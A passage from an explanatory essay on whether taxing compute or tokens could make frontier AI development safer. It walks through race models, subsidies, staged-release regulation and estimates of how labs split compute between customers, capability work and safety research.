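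People also disagree about how much delay is necessary. Amodei opposes a pause and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A tax would have to be enormous if Amodei is right about a year or two of delay, and no realistic rate would be enough if Lifland is right.

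### Whether slower means safer

A lab that buys less compute may also do less safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine this trade-off in a model of developers racing to build a powerful AI. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

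A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder a system gets to keep safe as it becomes more capable. Jensen and colleagues call that extra difficulty a "safety tax", which is not a government levy.

A developer's safety result is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 3 means odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one.

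When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ > α/β. Suppose a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c. This multiplies its performance by c^β and its safety by c^(α − θβ). If θ > α/β, the second exponent is negative, so using less compute makes the outcome safer.

When α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. The table shows the results for a developer that starts with a 75% chance of avoiding disaster. In the last column, the developer halves its performance compute but keeps all its safety compute.

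| θ | Odds of safety if all compute halves | Odds of safety if only performance compute halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | × 1.19 (78% chance) | × 1.68 (83% chance) |
| 1 | Unchanged (75% chance) | × 1.41 (81% chance) |
| 0.5 | × 0.84 (72% chance) | × 1.19 (78% chance) |

When θ is 1.5, the developer does less safety research but builds a system that is much easier to control. When θ is 0.5, the lost safety research matters more. If a tax exempted safety compute and the developer used as much of it as before, reducing performance compute would improve safety in all three cases, though the exemption would be hard to audit.

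Nobody knows θ for the most dangerous kinds of AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest it may be low or even negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. Supporters of a tax on frontier training would presumably say it is high for systems that might escape human control. But even at θ = 1.5, halving all compute raises the chance of safety by only three percentage points.

These results are theoretical. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameters but did not prove the rule mathematically. The developers in the model choose their compute only once and can't leave the race, so the model can't show how long a tax would delay anything.

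### Charging some developers more than others

A tax that exempts some developers gives them an advantage much like a subsidy. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising one developer's compute heavily enough can bring the chance of disaster close to zero, but a smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely. The large subsidy works because the other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can concentrate on safety. However, this amounts to creating a monopoly, and the near-zero result assumes that the developer gains nothing from better performance except winning the race.

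If one developer is better at turning compute into performance, the effect of a moderate subsidy depends on θ. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the weaker developer narrows the gap between the two and encourages both to neglect safety. Subsidising the stronger developer is better, because it then faces less pressure from its rival. When θ is very high, subsidising neither is best.

Helping the developer that cares more about safety isn't reliably good either. Jensen and colleagues find that it helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. In other cases, the rival may cut its safety spending to keep up, and the more careful developer may be unable to offset the cut.

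If danger rises steeply with capability, the earlier proposal to charge only frontier developers could intensify the race by narrowing the leader's advantage. The tax would also make the leader's model less capable, which should reduce the danger. Jensen and colleagues didn't model that tax, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

A 2021 study by Han and co-authors compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk under certain conditions, but only taxes could hold back more innovation than was worthwhile.

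### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

A developer that faces a corrective tax still acts on its own estimate of the harm it may do, which may be lower than the regulator's. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator. The developer can release a new system to everyone or test it on a limited group first, and can withdraw it later.

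Suppose releasing a system would earn the developer $100 million. The regulator expects the system to do $150 million of harm, but the developer expects only $40 million. If the government taxes the harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay $40 million and releases the system. Limited liability weakens the tax further, because a company can't pay for damage far beyond its means. It therefore has little reason to consider the worst outcomes, even if it agrees with the regulator about their probability.

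The government could instead charge the regulator's estimate of $150 million in advance, and the developer wouldn't release the system. But a tax is less effective at getting the developer to run a test of the right size. A larger test is more likely to reveal the danger but exposes more people to it. Suppose the best test has 10,000 users. With a single tax per user, an optimistic developer might recruit 20,000 and a more cautious one 5,000. The ideal tax would depend on what each developer believed, which the regulator can't observe. If the regulator asked, developers would exaggerate their worries to get a lower tax.

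Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages. The regulator allows immediate release of an AI system if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and otherwise limits the number of test users. After the test, it either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so every developer would use the full 10,000 test users allowed and the regulator would get the test it wanted. A tax could achieve the same result only if it jumped suddenly at the limit, for example by taking all the revenue of a developer that exceeded it.

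This rule depends on the regulator's judgement, because Guerreiro and colleagues use the regulator's beliefs to measure what is best for society. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will block useful systems. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxing actual damage works well when developers know much more than the regulator and the two mostly agree about the danger.

Some developers already limit releases to learn about risks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model under Project Glasswing. The rule is less helpful for the worst dangers, because if a developer can't reverse a release, the regulator has to allow or forbid it before anyone can learn from a test. The theoretical model also includes only one developer and doesn't cover training. A lab could still use a dangerous model for its own research unless the rule also applied to internal use.

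### Taxing use or taxing training

A lab that wants to do more safety research can take the compute from its customers or from capability research. Gan compares these options for a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the lab raises safety research to 14.8% by taking compute only from customers, the chance falls to 58% without delaying any new capability. If it does more of the safety research early, the chance falls to 51%.

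Slowing capability research alone has less effect. If the lab halves its research compute and keeps doing safety research as before, the chance of catastrophe is about 66% under Gan's equations. So a tax that doubled the price of compute would do less for safety than moving a tenth of the lab's compute from customers to safety research. A tenth of Anthropic's compute costs about $2.5 billion a year, roughly what a 3% levy on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would raise.

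Slowing capability research could even be harmful. It gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to existing dangerous models for longer. In Gan's model, slower research increases the total danger if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes. A tax that slows AI therefore helps only if safety researchers can use the extra time well.

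Gan decides where the extra safety compute should come from by comparing how much each source reduces risk for a given loss of service to customers. Taking compute from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab will no longer need for research at the end of the scenario. The best source depends on what share of the lab's compute customers will be able to use at that point. If it is above 63.5%, the lab should take the extra safety compute from customers, and if it is below, some should come from capability research. The share will be 95% if customers can use all the chips freed from research, but will stay at 45% if they can't use more than they do now.

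The threshold is sensitive to Gan's assumptions. It falls to 43% if the value of additional service to customers diminishes more slowly than Gan assumes, and rises above 100% if it diminishes much faster, in which case capability research should always contribute. Capability research should also contribute, regardless of how much customers can use later, if it takes more than 64% of compute instead of the 50% Gan assumes. By the earlier figure, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests taking compute from research, but research alone may account for less than 64%.

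Gan assumes that a regulator can dictate how a lab uses its compute. A tax leaves that choice to the lab, and taxing use could have the opposite effect from taxing training, because a tax on tokens makes serving customers less profitable and a lab might move chips from customers to capability research. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that a 1% rise in token prices reduces use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If customers bore all of a 10% token tax, they would use roughly 10% fewer tokens. At a lab where customers use 27% of the compute and capability research uses half, that would free 2.7% of the lab's compute. Moving it all to capability research would speed up progress by about 3%.

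The lab would also lose revenue, which could slow its development later. At Anthropic, where demand has exceeded capacity, a small token tax might neither speed up development nor slow it, because other customers would be waiting to use the compute. Still, a token tax is a poor way to slow frontier development if the tax could speed it up at first.

A tax on training encourages a lab to move chips from capability research to serving customers, so it is more likely to slow progress. But it doesn't encourage the lab to do more safety research unless the law exempts that research or requires a minimum amount. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, sets no minimum for safety compute. Enforcing an exemption or a minimum would require better records than labs now keep. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research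 compute in one week of 2026, but it relied on best-effort labels. Until labs can account for how they use their compute, a government could more reliably increase safety research by spending the tax revenue on it.
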